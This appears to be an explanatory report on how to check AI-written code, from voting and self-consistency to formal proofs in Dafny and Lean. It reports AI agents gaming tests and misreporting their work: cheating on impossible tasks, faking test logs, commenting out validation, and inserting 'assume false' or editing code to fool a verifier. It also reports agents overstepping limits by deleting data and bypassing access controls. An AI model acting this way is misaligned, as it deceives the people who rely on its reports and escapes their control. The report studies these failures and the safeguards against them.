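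Measured rates of cheating vary widely with the situation. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), where honest success was possible, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 never used an exploit, while Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview did so in 4.6% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. On impossible coding problems, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 37.5%, according to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. Low rates on ordinary tasks are therefore weak evidence of what an agent will do when it gets stuck.

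### What users report when agents fail

Al Hasan and Biswas looked for such behaviour in everyday work. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), they searched 16,586 reports on the GitHub pages of 13 code models and tools, including Claude Code, and confirmed 547 cases in which an agent caused harm during an ordinary task. Together with 185 research papers, these gave them a taxonomy of 33 kinds of failure in seven groups. One case can belong to several kinds. These are the most relevant ones here, along with the three most common:

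| Kind of failure | What the agent did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Ignored an explicit instruction | 221 |
| Destructive operation | Deleted code or data without permission | 134 |
| Authorization bypass | Got around an access limit | 100 |
| Deception | Claimed to have done something it hadn't | 86 |
| Fabrication | Also produced false evidence, such as an invented test log | 53 |
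| False assurance | Presented unchecked or faulty work as reliable | 50 |
| Evasive repair | Hid an error instead of fixing it | 13 |

In one evasive repair, an agent that had to fix a type mismatch commented out the validation code that caused the error and left a note to finish the work later. The program then compiled without the validation. Al Hasan and Biswas use the word "deception" only to describe what the agent wrote, and don't claim that it intended to mislead anyone.

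Al Hasan and Biswas also attributed 122 of the 547 cases (22.3%) to the agent pursuing a stand-in for success, such as a passing test, at the expense of the real goal. This finding is less certain than the counts in the table because it relies on interpreting users' accounts. None of the figures measure how often agents fail, since users rarely report tasks that went well. Users are also more likely to complain about a deleted database than a silently skipped test, which may partly explain why Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 cases as high or critical in severity.

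### Making the tests harder to game

Telling the model not to cheat helps somewhat. On the impossible coding problems, the instruction lowered Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 37.5% to 20.0% and Opus 4.6's from 45.0% to 37.5%. Both models still cheated often enough to need outside checks.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) builds several safeguards into its grader. The grader compiles the agent's source code from scratch instead of using a program the agent left behind. It runs that code under a restricted account that can't read the expected answers or change the score. If the build fails, or fewer tests run than should have, the agent gets no credit for that step, so it can't pass by preventing a test from running. Some of the official tests are public, so the grader also uses altered versions with answers the agent has never seen, which a lookup table of known answers would fail.

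A team can apply the same ideas to its own agent by running the tests on a separate machine, from a copy the agent can't edit, and attaching the real output to the agent's report. It should also keep some tests hidden and avoid showing the agent their results after every attempt. Otherwise the agent can gradually fit its code to those tests, and they stop being an independent check. These measures make results harder to fake, but they don't catch mistakes on inputs that nobody tested. Ruling those out would take a proof that covers every input.

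## Does agreement between several answers show that code is correct?

Without a proof, or tests from someone who knows the right answers, a team can have a model do the work more than once and check whether the results agree. The team can compare several programs for the same task, which is the basis of majority voting. It can also run a program against tests that the model wrote separately, or check whether new code written from the model's description of the program behaves the same way. Each of these checks can expose a mistake made only once, but not one that both sides of the comparison share.

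### Comparing programs by what they do

Votes on a maths problem are easy to count because the answers are numbers. With programs, the text is a poor guide. Suppose a model writes the check for coupons that work until 31 March five times:

```python
today <= coupon["until"]               # A
not today > coupon["until"]            # B
(coupon["until"] - today).days >= 0    # C
today < coupon["until"]                # D
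(coupon["until"] - today).days > 0     # E
```

A and D differ by one character but disagree about the last day. A and C look quite different but always agree.

*Semantic Voting* (2026) gives a typical procedure for behavioural clustering. It runs every program on the same inputs, with a limit of five seconds per run, and records the returned value, the type of error or the timeout. Programs with identical records form a cluster. The procedure returns the shortest program from the largest cluster in which every run succeeded. If there is no such cluster, it uses the largest cluster of any kind.

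When the inputs are 24 March, 31 March and 1 April, programs A, B and C form the largest cluster, and the procedure returns A because it is the shortest of the three. Without 31 March, all five programs fall into one cluster, and the procedure returns D, which is wrong.

If two programs differ on a share $\delta$ of all inputs, the chance that $m$ random inputs all miss the difference is $(1-\delta)^m$. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) argues that a few hundred inputs are usually enough, because most real defects affect a sizable share of inputs. But the coupon bug affects only one day, so 100 dates drawn at random from a year would miss it 76% of the time, and 1,000 would miss it 6% of the time. It's better to include boundary values deliberately or to search for inputs that expose differences. *Code Generation by Differential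 Test Time Scaling* (2026) searches for them with fuzzing, which repeatedly alters inputs to trigger new behaviour.

Strict clustering also separates two good programs that differ in a single unusual case. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, give partial credit instead. If $o_{i,k}$ is the output of program $i$ on input $k$, the program's score is the number of times its outputs match those of the other programs:

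$$S_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{k} [\,o_{i,k} = o_{j,k}\,]$$

The small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 64 programs for each contest problem. A single program was correct 30.8% of the time on average, while the program with the highest score was correct 41.2% of the time. Comparing the programs' texts through embeddings helped only slightly. The inputs came from the benchmark's own tests, without the answers, so a team that has to invent its inputs would probably gain less.

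Agents that work on repositories often compare patches by their text rather than their behavior. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), one system groups patches by their syntax and another by their embeddings. This is probably because a patch may change several files and has no single function to call. A model can also judge whether two programs are equivalent, but *Functional Entropy* (2026) warns that wrongly judging different programs equivalent inflates confidence in incorrect code.

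### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a model writes five programs, each correct with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three are correct is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{5-k} = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 \approx 0.84$$

If the five programs share every error, they are all right or all wrong, and the vote is correct 70% of the time, no better than one program. Real cases lie between fully shared and fully independent errors. Suppose the model misreads 20% of tasks and always fails them, and on the rest each program is independently correct 87.5% of the time. One program is still correct 70% of the time. Five votes raise this to 79%, but no number of votes can raise it above 80%.

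Voting can work even if most programs are wrong, as long as they are wrong in different ways. If each program is correct only 40% of the time, a strict majority of five is correct 32% of the time. But if no two wrong programs behave alike, two correct ones are enough to form the largest cluster, and at least two of the five are correct 66% of the time. *UCoder* (2025) states this assumption as "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse", but the evidence is mostly against it.

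### Why separately written programs fail together

Programs can be written independently and still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, trace this explanation to Eckhardt and Lee's classic model of software failure. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of programs that fail on input $x$. Then the chance that two programs both fail on a random input is

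$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

Suppose programs fail on 1% of inputs on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together on 0.01% of them. If half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 2% of inputs and none fail elsewhere, the average is still 1%, but two programs fail together on 0.5% of inputs, 50 times as often. Language models can also fail together because they learn from much of the same public code and explanations.

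Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much less voting helps when programs fail on the same tests. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, and the researchers kept those that passed three basic tests. Voting among five programs raised average reliability, meaning the chance of passing every test, from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The share was only 24% when all five programs came from the same model, and varying the prompt made hardly any difference. Failures coincided even more often on edge cases.

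(The starting figure of 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the number of programs that passed every test, which is about 68% of those kept. Averaging over problems rather than programs may explain part of the gap.)

The cause was often a shared approach. For one problem, many programs used a long loop instead of a direct formula, and they all failed on the same large inputs. No combination of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while its strongest combination, with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97.

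Programs written by full agents also fail on the same inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents such as Claude Code and Codex. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

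Most of the shared failures came from the specification's requirement to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than needed to contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But a single program caused more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for one program would have been about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times. The Codex programs that passed the entry test never failed, so choosing a better agent would have helped more than voting.

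### Agreement between code and generated tests

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an influential method, adds generated tests to the vote. A model writes many programs and, separately, many tests, each with an input and an expected output. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass.

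In the paper's example, the task is to return the square of a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, so they score 2 × 3 = 6. A third program passes four tests, but no other program passes the same four, so it scores only 1 × 4 = 4. A few wrong tests therefore don't decide the result.

With 100 programs per problem, CodeT raised the score of an early OpenAI model on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 47.0% to 65.8%. Clustering the programs by output alone reached 55.1%, so the expected answers in the tests helped. On much harder contest problems, the score rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

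CodeT assumes that wrong programs rarely agree and that the model samples programs and tests independently. If most of the coupon programs and most of the tests wrongly exclude 31 March, the wrong programs form the larger group and pass more tests, so multiplying the two counts widens their lead.

### What disagreement reveals

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two programs return different results for an input that has only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use this to estimate errors without a reference answer. They define incoherence, $I$, as the chance that two programs sampled for the same task differ on a random input, and error, $E$, as the chance that one program is wrong on a random input. A disagreement requires the first or the second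 program to be wrong, and each is wrong with probability $E$, so

$$I \le E + E = 2E$$

If two programs disagree on 20% of inputs, their average error rate must be at least 10%. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit on their error, since a mistake that both programs share causes no disagreement.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of short Python problems, with ten programs and 1,000 inputs per problem. On MBPP, a set of basic tasks, disagreement between the programs revealed 69% of the problems with errors. On HumanEval, it revealed 66%. When the programs did not disagree, the average error was still 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% over all problems, and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 11%. Some of the remaining error may come from vague task descriptions or faulty reference programs.

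Each extra program reveals less than the one before. These are the results for GPT-4o on the 426 MBPP problems:

| Programs per problem | Faulty problems detected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | $1.76 |
| 10 | 72% | $8.81 |
| 50 | 81% | $43.95 |

Writing just one more program is therefore a cheap check. A higher temperature also helped, because it made the programs more varied.

Valentin and colleagues say that the method has no false positives. That is true only if each input has a single right output. If a task leaves the order of results open, two correct programs can give different outputs. The method also doesn't show which program is wrong, but it can help find a good question to ask the user. The coupon programs give different results only for 31 March, which is the case the owner needs to clarify.

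*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) measures how widely programs from several models spread over the behavioural clusters, to catch mistakes that one model repeats. This can help only if the models' mistakes differ.

### From code to description and back

*Beyond Accuracy* (Min, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduces IdentityChain, which tests whether a model is consistent with itself. The model writes a program, describes it, and writes a second program from the description. The test compares the two programs' outputs, including any error messages. A model can do well on this test by repeating the same wrong program.

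*EvaLooop* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeats this cycle up to ten times and runs the benchmark's tests on every new program, stopping at the first failure. After each success, the model describes its code in the format of the original task, then writes the next program from that description.

In one example, o3-mini had to check whether a list contains consecutive integers without duplicates. By the fifth loop, the task had changed to checking for "an unbroken sequence of consecutive integers from its minimum to its maximum value". The new program accepted 1, 2, 2, 3 and failed. It matched the new description, which omits the rule about duplicates, although Fang and colleagues call the two descriptions equivalent.

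The metric is called Average Sustainable Loops (ASL). If $n_i$ of the $T$ tasks last exactly $i$ loops and $M$ is the maximum number of loops, then

$$\text{ASL} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} n_i\, i^2\, s_i}{M\,T}$$

The factor $s_i$ is an average similarity between successive descriptions. Successful loops count as 1, and GPT-4 Turbo rates the similarity at the point of failure. With $M = 10$, a perfect score is 10.

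ASL squares $i$, so it isn't an average number of loops, despite its name. For example, a model that lasts five loops on every task scores at most 2.5, while one that lasts ten loops on half the tasks and immediately fails the rest scores 5, even though both average five loops.

Fang and colleagues ranked 96 models on an extended version of MBPP. All are now well behind the best:

| Rank | Model | ASL | Change from ranking by first attempt |
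|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4 | 7.786 | Up 2 |
| 2 | Qwen3-235B | 7.689 | Up 6 |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.518 | Up 6 |
| 6 | o3-mini | 7.456 | Down 2 |
| 11 | o1 | 7.285 | Down 9 |
| 28 | Llama-3.1-405B | 6.787 | Up 10 |

In the paper's results, initial skill correlates with robustness, although the paper concludes that it doesn't. Fewer than one in ten pairs of models swap places between the skill and robustness rankings. Some of this correlation is built in, since a task that fails at the first attempt adds nothing to ASL. Small differences between the top models also mean little, because changing the temperature moved o4-mini's score between 7.317 and 7.622, a wider range than the gap between first and fourth place.

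### Should the loop replace attack-based tests?

Fang and colleagues argue that attack-based tests are a poor way to compare models. When they rewrote prompts in capitals, with labelled sections or with wordy instructions, the scores of most of the 13 models hardly changed. Which models did better also depended on the attack. Labelled sections lowered DeepSeek-Coder-7B's score from 64.6% to 1.1% but barely affected Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, while wordy instructions lowered Qwen's score from 76.2% to 54.5% and barely affected DeepSeek's. In an agent, moreover, much of the input comes from the model itself.

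The last point is a good reason to use the loop, which resembles the handover from a planner to a coder. The other two points are weaker. Three mild changes of format can't show that attacks in general are ineffective, and the renames XOXO found by searching did far more damage. Knowing that two models have different weaknesses is also useful, and a single score would hide this.

The paper's own data show that rewording can still matter. Fang and colleagues collected 46 descriptions from failed loops and gave them to 30 strong models. On one problem, 18 of the 30 solved the original version but failed the new one. The descriptions came from tasks on which at least five models had already failed, so they weren't typical. Some also changed the task by demanding a particular algorithm or dropping a helpful hint.

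### Does a stable loop show understanding?

EvaLooop's tests catch many mistakes that a model repeats when it rewrites a program. In one task, a program had to find the element that occurs only once in a sorted list. The model wrote two programs with the same logic and the same flaw, which IdentityChain would have counted as consistent. EvaLooop's tests rejected the first one. But a mistake that the tests don't cover can survive all ten loops. For example, if a coupon is valid until 31 March but the program wrongly rejects it on that day, the model can accurately describe the program as accepting dates before the "until" date, and then write the same wrong program again.

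Even if the code stays correct throughout the loop, that is weak evidence that the model understands it. The MBPP benchmark has been public for years, so a model may recognise a problem and recall its solution. A model can also preserve the code's behaviour by describing each line without understanding what the code is for.

GPT-5.2 classified 5,487 failures from later loops, attributing 37.3% to the description and 62.7% to the new code. If this classification is right, models more often failed to follow an adequate description than wrote a bad one. The o3-mini example shows how easily a judge could misclassify a failure. A harder test would use unpublished problems and have a different model write code from the description.

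### What does choosing among several patches gain?

Each additional vote requires another full run of the agent, and the gains from simple voting soon become too small to justify the extra runs. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), majority voting over patches levelled off at 39% to 40% on SWE-bench Verified. The paper's main method ranks patches by running tests and uses voting only to break ties.

A separate model can choose instead. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports a test with one patch each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. In *SWE-World* (2026), a model trained to predict test results chose among eight patches from a 32-billion-parameter agent. The table compares these results with two from short problems. The last column is the ceiling for a perfect choice:

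| Source | Candidates | One attempt, on average | After choosing | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, HumanEval | 100 | 47.0% | 65.8% | 92.1% |
| Launer and colleagues, contest problems | 64 | 30.8% | 41.2% | 48.9% |
| *SWE-World*, SWE-bench Verified | 8 | 55.0% | 68.2% | – |
| *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Choosing well among the patches matters as much as generating many of them. With the same eight candidates, two other trained verifiers in *SWE-World* reached only 59.4% and 59.6%. Scoring each patch separately takes few model calls, but the scores have to be comparable across patches. According to *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), comparing patches in pairs avoids that requirement but takes more calls.

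The extra runs are harder to justify for a strong agent. Claude Opus 4.5 alone solved 76.8% of the 500 tasks in the three-model test. Adding two more agents and a verifier raised this to 78.2%, a gain of seven tasks. On another 31 tasks, at least one of the three patches passed, but the verifier chose one that failed.

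## How can generated code be proved correct, and how often does it work?

A proof covers every allowed input, so unlike agreement between programs, it can rule out a mistake that they all share, provided that the specification is right. Proving code correct requires the code, a formal specification of what it must do, and a proof that it does so, which a verifier checks. Success rates depend heavily on whether the model has to write all three or only the proof.

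### Finding the largest number in a list

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This method returns the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant m in a
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
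  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which the caller has to satisfy. The length of the list, `|a|`, must be more than zero, because an empty list has no largest number. The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition, which requires that the result `m` is in the list and that no element exceeds it. The `invariant` lines belong to the proof and have no effect when the program runs.

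A loop can run any number of times, so Dafny can't check each pass separately. Instead, it uses loop invariants, which are statements that hold before the loop starts and after every pass. The last one here says that `m` is at least as large as each of the first `i` elements. For the list 3, 7, 5, the values are:

| Moment | `i` | `m` | Elements examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 1 | 3 | 3 |
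| After the first pass | 2 | 7 | 3, 7 |
| After the second pass | 3 | 7 | 3, 7, 5 |

Dafny proves the method correct for all lists by checking the invariants at three points. At the start, `m` equals `a[0]`, which is in the list and is the only element examined so far.

Next, Dafny assumes that the invariants hold before any given pass through the loop and checks that they still hold after it. If `a[i]` is larger than `m`, it becomes the new `m`. The new `m` is therefore in the list, and it is larger than every earlier element because those are at most the old `m`. If `a[i]` isn't larger, `m` stays the same and is at least as large as `a[i]`. In both cases, `m` is now at least as large as each of the first `i + 1` elements, so the invariant holds again after `i` increases by 1.

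When the loop ends, `i` is at least `|a|`. It also can't exceed `|a|`, by the first invariant, so the two are equal. The "first `i` elements" are then the whole list, so the postcondition holds. The loop must end because `|a| - i` shrinks with every pass and can't fall below zero.

Suppose the method started with `m := 0` and `i := 0` instead, and the first invariant allowed `i` to be 0. The method would pass any test that used only positive numbers, but Dafny would reject it, because 0 might not be in the list. Dafny can also reject a correct program. Without the last invariant, the original method would still work, but Dafny couldn't prove the postcondition, because it uses only the invariants to work out what the loop has done.

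### Automatic solvers and written-out proofs

Dafny turns each check into a logical formula and passes it to an automatic solver, Z3, which tries to show that no values of the variables make the formula false. The check fails if the solver finds such values or runs out of time. Verus does much the same for Rust, a widely used language for fast, low-level software.

In Lean, the author writes out the proof steps. This is the step for a pass in which `m` changes, where `x` is an earlier element and `y` is the new maximum:

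```lean
example (x m y : Int) (h1 : x ≤ m) (h2 : m < y) : x ≤ y := by
  exact Int.le_trans h1 (Int.le_of_lt h2)
```

The last line weakens `m < y` to `m ≤ y` and combines it with `x ≤ m`. A small program called the kernel checks every step. Lean can find easy steps like this one automatically, but longer arguments need more guidance.

Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from the file alone, whereas a pass in Verus is a solver's result that can't be rechecked outside Verus. But their Lean proofs are about Rust programs translated into Lean, so the translation has to be right too. They ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched that of the original.

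### Generate, verify, repair

Most systems run in a loop in which the model writes a proof, the verifier checks it, and the model revises it using the error messages. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs suit language models because the verifier rejects invalid proofs and the model just has to try again.

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) built such a loop for Dafny, with up to 20 attempts per task. The loop gives the model its previous attempt, the verifier's error messages and running notes on lessons from earlier attempts. If the last invariant of `Max` were missing, for example, Dafny would report the postcondition it couldn't prove.

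Breen and colleagues tested the loop on DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs with the invariants and other proof hints removed. Gemini 3.1 Pro restored enough hints to verify 68.5% of the programs in a single attempt and 92.7% (725 programs) with the loop. Most of the gain came in the first five rounds.

Error messages help more than extra attempts, at least for strong models. In *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 proved 20.5% of a sample of 200 problems with ten independent attempts at each, and 48.5% with ten rounds of repair from error messages. Each round gives the model new information, which a self-check does not.

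*DafnyPro*, by Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026), adds two aids. One removes invariants that Dafny can't prove and checks whether the rest are enough, so the model doesn't waste attempts on invariants it doesn't need. The other lists eight general proof tricks, such as stating that a slice containing the whole array equals the array. With both, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, reached 86.2% on DafnyBench. The tricks alone added 10 points.

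### Stopping the model from changing the problem

A model can also satisfy the verifier by making the problem easier. In one case Banerjee and colleagues describe, the model was supposed to add only invariants, but it also changed `b := a + 1` to `b := a`, so any proof would have been about a different program. DafnyPro therefore removes all annotations from the model's answer and rejects it unless the remaining code is identical to the original.

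Another trick is to write `assume false`. Dafny accepts the assumption without proof, and since anything follows from a contradiction, every check passes. AxDafny rejects such shortcuts with a text filter and requires all the original `requires` and `ensures` lines to be present. A second model checks for subtler changes, such as redefining a term in the specification so that it is always true. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) prevents such redefinitions by locking the specification and every definition it depends on.

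These differences make the results harder to compare. AxDafny scored 6.5 points higher than DafnyPro on DafnyBench, but it used a much newer model. As Breen and colleagues describe them, AxDafny's automatic checks also don't compare the executable code with the original, so they could miss a change like the one to `b`.

### Proving given code or writing everything

VeriContest tests how well models write specifications, code and proofs, both separately and together. It has 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust, each with a description, an expert-reviewed specification, working code and a Verus proof. In a single attempt, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the description for 97.5% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.2%. Given both the specification and the code, it wrote a valid proof for 13.8%. It produced all three from the description alone for only 6.8%.

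Multiplying the three separate rates gives 7.7%, so the low overall rate is about what we would expect if the parts failed independently. The parts can also interfere with each other. GPT-5.5's coding score fell from 97.5% to 84.5% when it received the formal specification along with the description. A common mistake among the models was copying specification-only types into the code.

Breen and colleagues also created LCB-Pro-Dafny, a set of 250 contest problems in which the model gets the description and the specification but has to write both the code and the proof. These are the results by what the model received:

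| Given to the model | Benchmark | One attempt | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and code | DafnyBench | 68.5% | 92.7% |
| Specification and code | VeriContest | 13.8% | 48.5% |
| Description and specification | LCB-Pro-Dafny | 11.6% | 56.4% |
| Description only | VeriContest | 6.8% | – |

The VeriContest figure with repair comes from the sample of 200 problems. The first two rows show that results can depend as much on the choice of problems as on the task.

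Code that passes the verifier can still be too slow to use. Of AxDafny's 127 verified solutions to the easy and medium problems in LCB-Pro-Dafny, only 38 passed the contest's own tests. The others gave no wrong answers but ran out of time or memory, because the specifications don't limit running time or memory use, and simple, slow code is often easier to prove correct. Converting the programs from Dafny to Python also slowed them down.

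Some studies report much higher rates from plain-language requests, but under easier conditions. In *Diversifying to Verify*, Yu and Martins (2026) had a model write a specification for each task and then, without changing the specification, write four versions of the program, pairing arrays or lists with loops or recursion. They checked the programs with Why3, another tool that relies on automatic solvers. At least one version passed for 49 of 73 tasks, compared with 44 for the best single style, so writing the same program in several ways helped a little. But they had chosen tasks suited to verification, and they accepted a specification once it agreed with the task's examples, which doesn't show that the specification is complete.

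*From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on 11 problems. The models almost always failed when they had only the description. With a method signature and feedback from Dafny, Gemma 4-31B passed on 10 of the 11, but 11 problems are too few to give a reliable rate.

### The same algorithms in three tools

Scores in Dafny, Verus and Lean usually come from different problems. To compare the tools fairly, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, wrote matching specifications of 77 textbook algorithms for all three. The model had to write the code and the proof. Gemini 3 Flash had 15 rounds of repair, and GPT-5.3 Codex had eight:

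| Model | Result | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Verified | 55.8% | 26.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Verified and as requested | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Verified | 49.4% | 14.3% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Verified and as requested | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

For the stricter result, another model checked whether the program used the requested algorithm. This excluded programs that relied on cheats such as false assumptions, but also legitimate programs that used a simpler method. Those programs could still satisfy the specification, so the stricter rates understate how often the code was correct.

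In Dafny, models could usually write valid code and concentrate on the logic. In Verus, they often got stuck on syntax, and in Lean they sometimes invented proof commands or lemmas (smaller theorems that a proof builds on) that don't exist. Lean was harder partly because the study kept the specifications identical across languages, which meant writing them in a style that doesn't suit Lean. Gemini's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over the 15 rounds of repair, but the open model GPT-OSS-120B soon stopped improving and would have done at least as well with fresh attempts.

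### What changed in late 2026

By October 2026, writing the proofs was no longer the bottleneck on VeriContest. Serbanuta and colleagues translated the specifications and code of all 1,007 problems in the version they used into Lean, and agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. The agents could revise a proof up to 40 times, but 71% of the proofs passed the first official check.

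One of the programs reverses the digits of a number. It moves digits one at a time from the original number to the result, so halfway through, neither number is the answer. The agent's invariant is that continuing correctly from the current state always leads to the right answer. VeriContest's own proof uses essentially the same idea, though the agent hadn't been given that proof. The agent wrote about 150 lines of Lean in about two minutes.

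Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten rounds, so the change of tool doesn't explain the improvement. The reference proofs had been public since May and may have been in its training data. That can't explain the Lean results, because no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

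Cheaper models did well too. Sonnet 5.5, at its lowest reasoning setting, proved all of the 50 theorems that took Opus longest. On a sample of ten theorems, Haiku 4.5 proved none, while its successor Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every setting except the lowest. In a second run of the whole benchmark, the small model GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first, and Opus then attempted the 179 it failed to prove. This cut the recorded cost to $643.

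All of these agents received the specification and the code. Serbanuta and colleagues didn't repeat the task of writing everything from a description, so their work doesn't provide a replacement for the 6.8% figure, which is out of date. Specification writing has probably improved too. ScienceToStartup, summarizing a May 2026 paper, reports that Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, a benchmark of short functions in Lean.

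### Proofs for larger software

Real software consists of many parts that depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of software, using 43 Lean repositories with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. A repository counted as solved only if the agent proved everything in it. The best agent solved 27 repositories, and ten were not solved by any agent.

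The agents struggled most with properties that involve several modules. They tried to prove each specification separately instead of first proving lemmas that many proofs could share. Being free to choose the code sometimes helped, because an agent could replace a complicated algorithm with one that was easier to prove correct. On harder repositories, though, changing one function often broke proofs elsewhere. The tests date from August 2026 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

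Wesselink and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 verify 37 published algorithms in Dafny, most of them for analysing networks. The result has 74,539 lines, including more than 2,300 lemmas. One of the algorithms tests whether a network stays connected after the removal of any two points, and apparently nobody had verified it by machine before. A person approved each specification and stepped in when the agent got stuck. Nineteen of the algorithms took about a day each, but one took 123 days, including long pauses. The algorithms are well known, so the models had probably seen descriptions of them in training.

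The largest result covers existing software but proves much less about each program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

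The specifications came from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random input to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion on any input under 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds for a model of the processor and operating system. The proofs don't show that the libraries give correct results, since a library that always returned the wrong answer could still pass. But hardly anyone had to write a specification, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

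An existing program can also serve as the specification, though this preserves any bugs it has. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents wrote faster versions of programs and proved in Lean that they behave the same as the originals. Whole applications sped up less than single functions, and in four scenarios they didn't speed up at all.

Agents can also write the specifications for real projects. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, reports that agents wrote more than 1,200 theorems about three codebases with almost no human work, and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The number of theorems doesn't measure how much of the code's important behaviour they cover.

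### What a proof costs

Before language models, proving code correct took years of expert work. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 11 person-years, according to Erfan and colleagues. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that CompCert, a verified C compiler, has eight lines of proof for every line of compiler code. Erfan and colleagues report a ratio of more than three to one, so the two sources probably count different things.

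Models have made verification much faster. A talk from Lean (2026) describes how the researcher Ilya Sergey verified a safety checker for the programming language Move with Claude's help. The 39,000-line project took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey still had to supply the new proof ideas.

Proofs are still long. The median VeriContest problem has 33 lines of code, 26 of specification and 94 of proof, and the longest proof has 1,769 lines. The verifier checks the proof, so nobody has to read it, but someone has to read the specification. When the code changes, the agent may also have to repair the proof.

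Automatic solvers are also unstable. A small change to a proof can make a check run out of time, even if the mathematics stays the same. One of the algorithms that Wesselink and colleagues verified finds the points that every route to a given place must pass through. Verifying it led to 36 such timeouts because the solver was processing too many facts at once. The agent hid most definitions from the solver and used lemmas to supply only the facts needed at each point. This removed all the timeouts and cut the solver's work by 93%.

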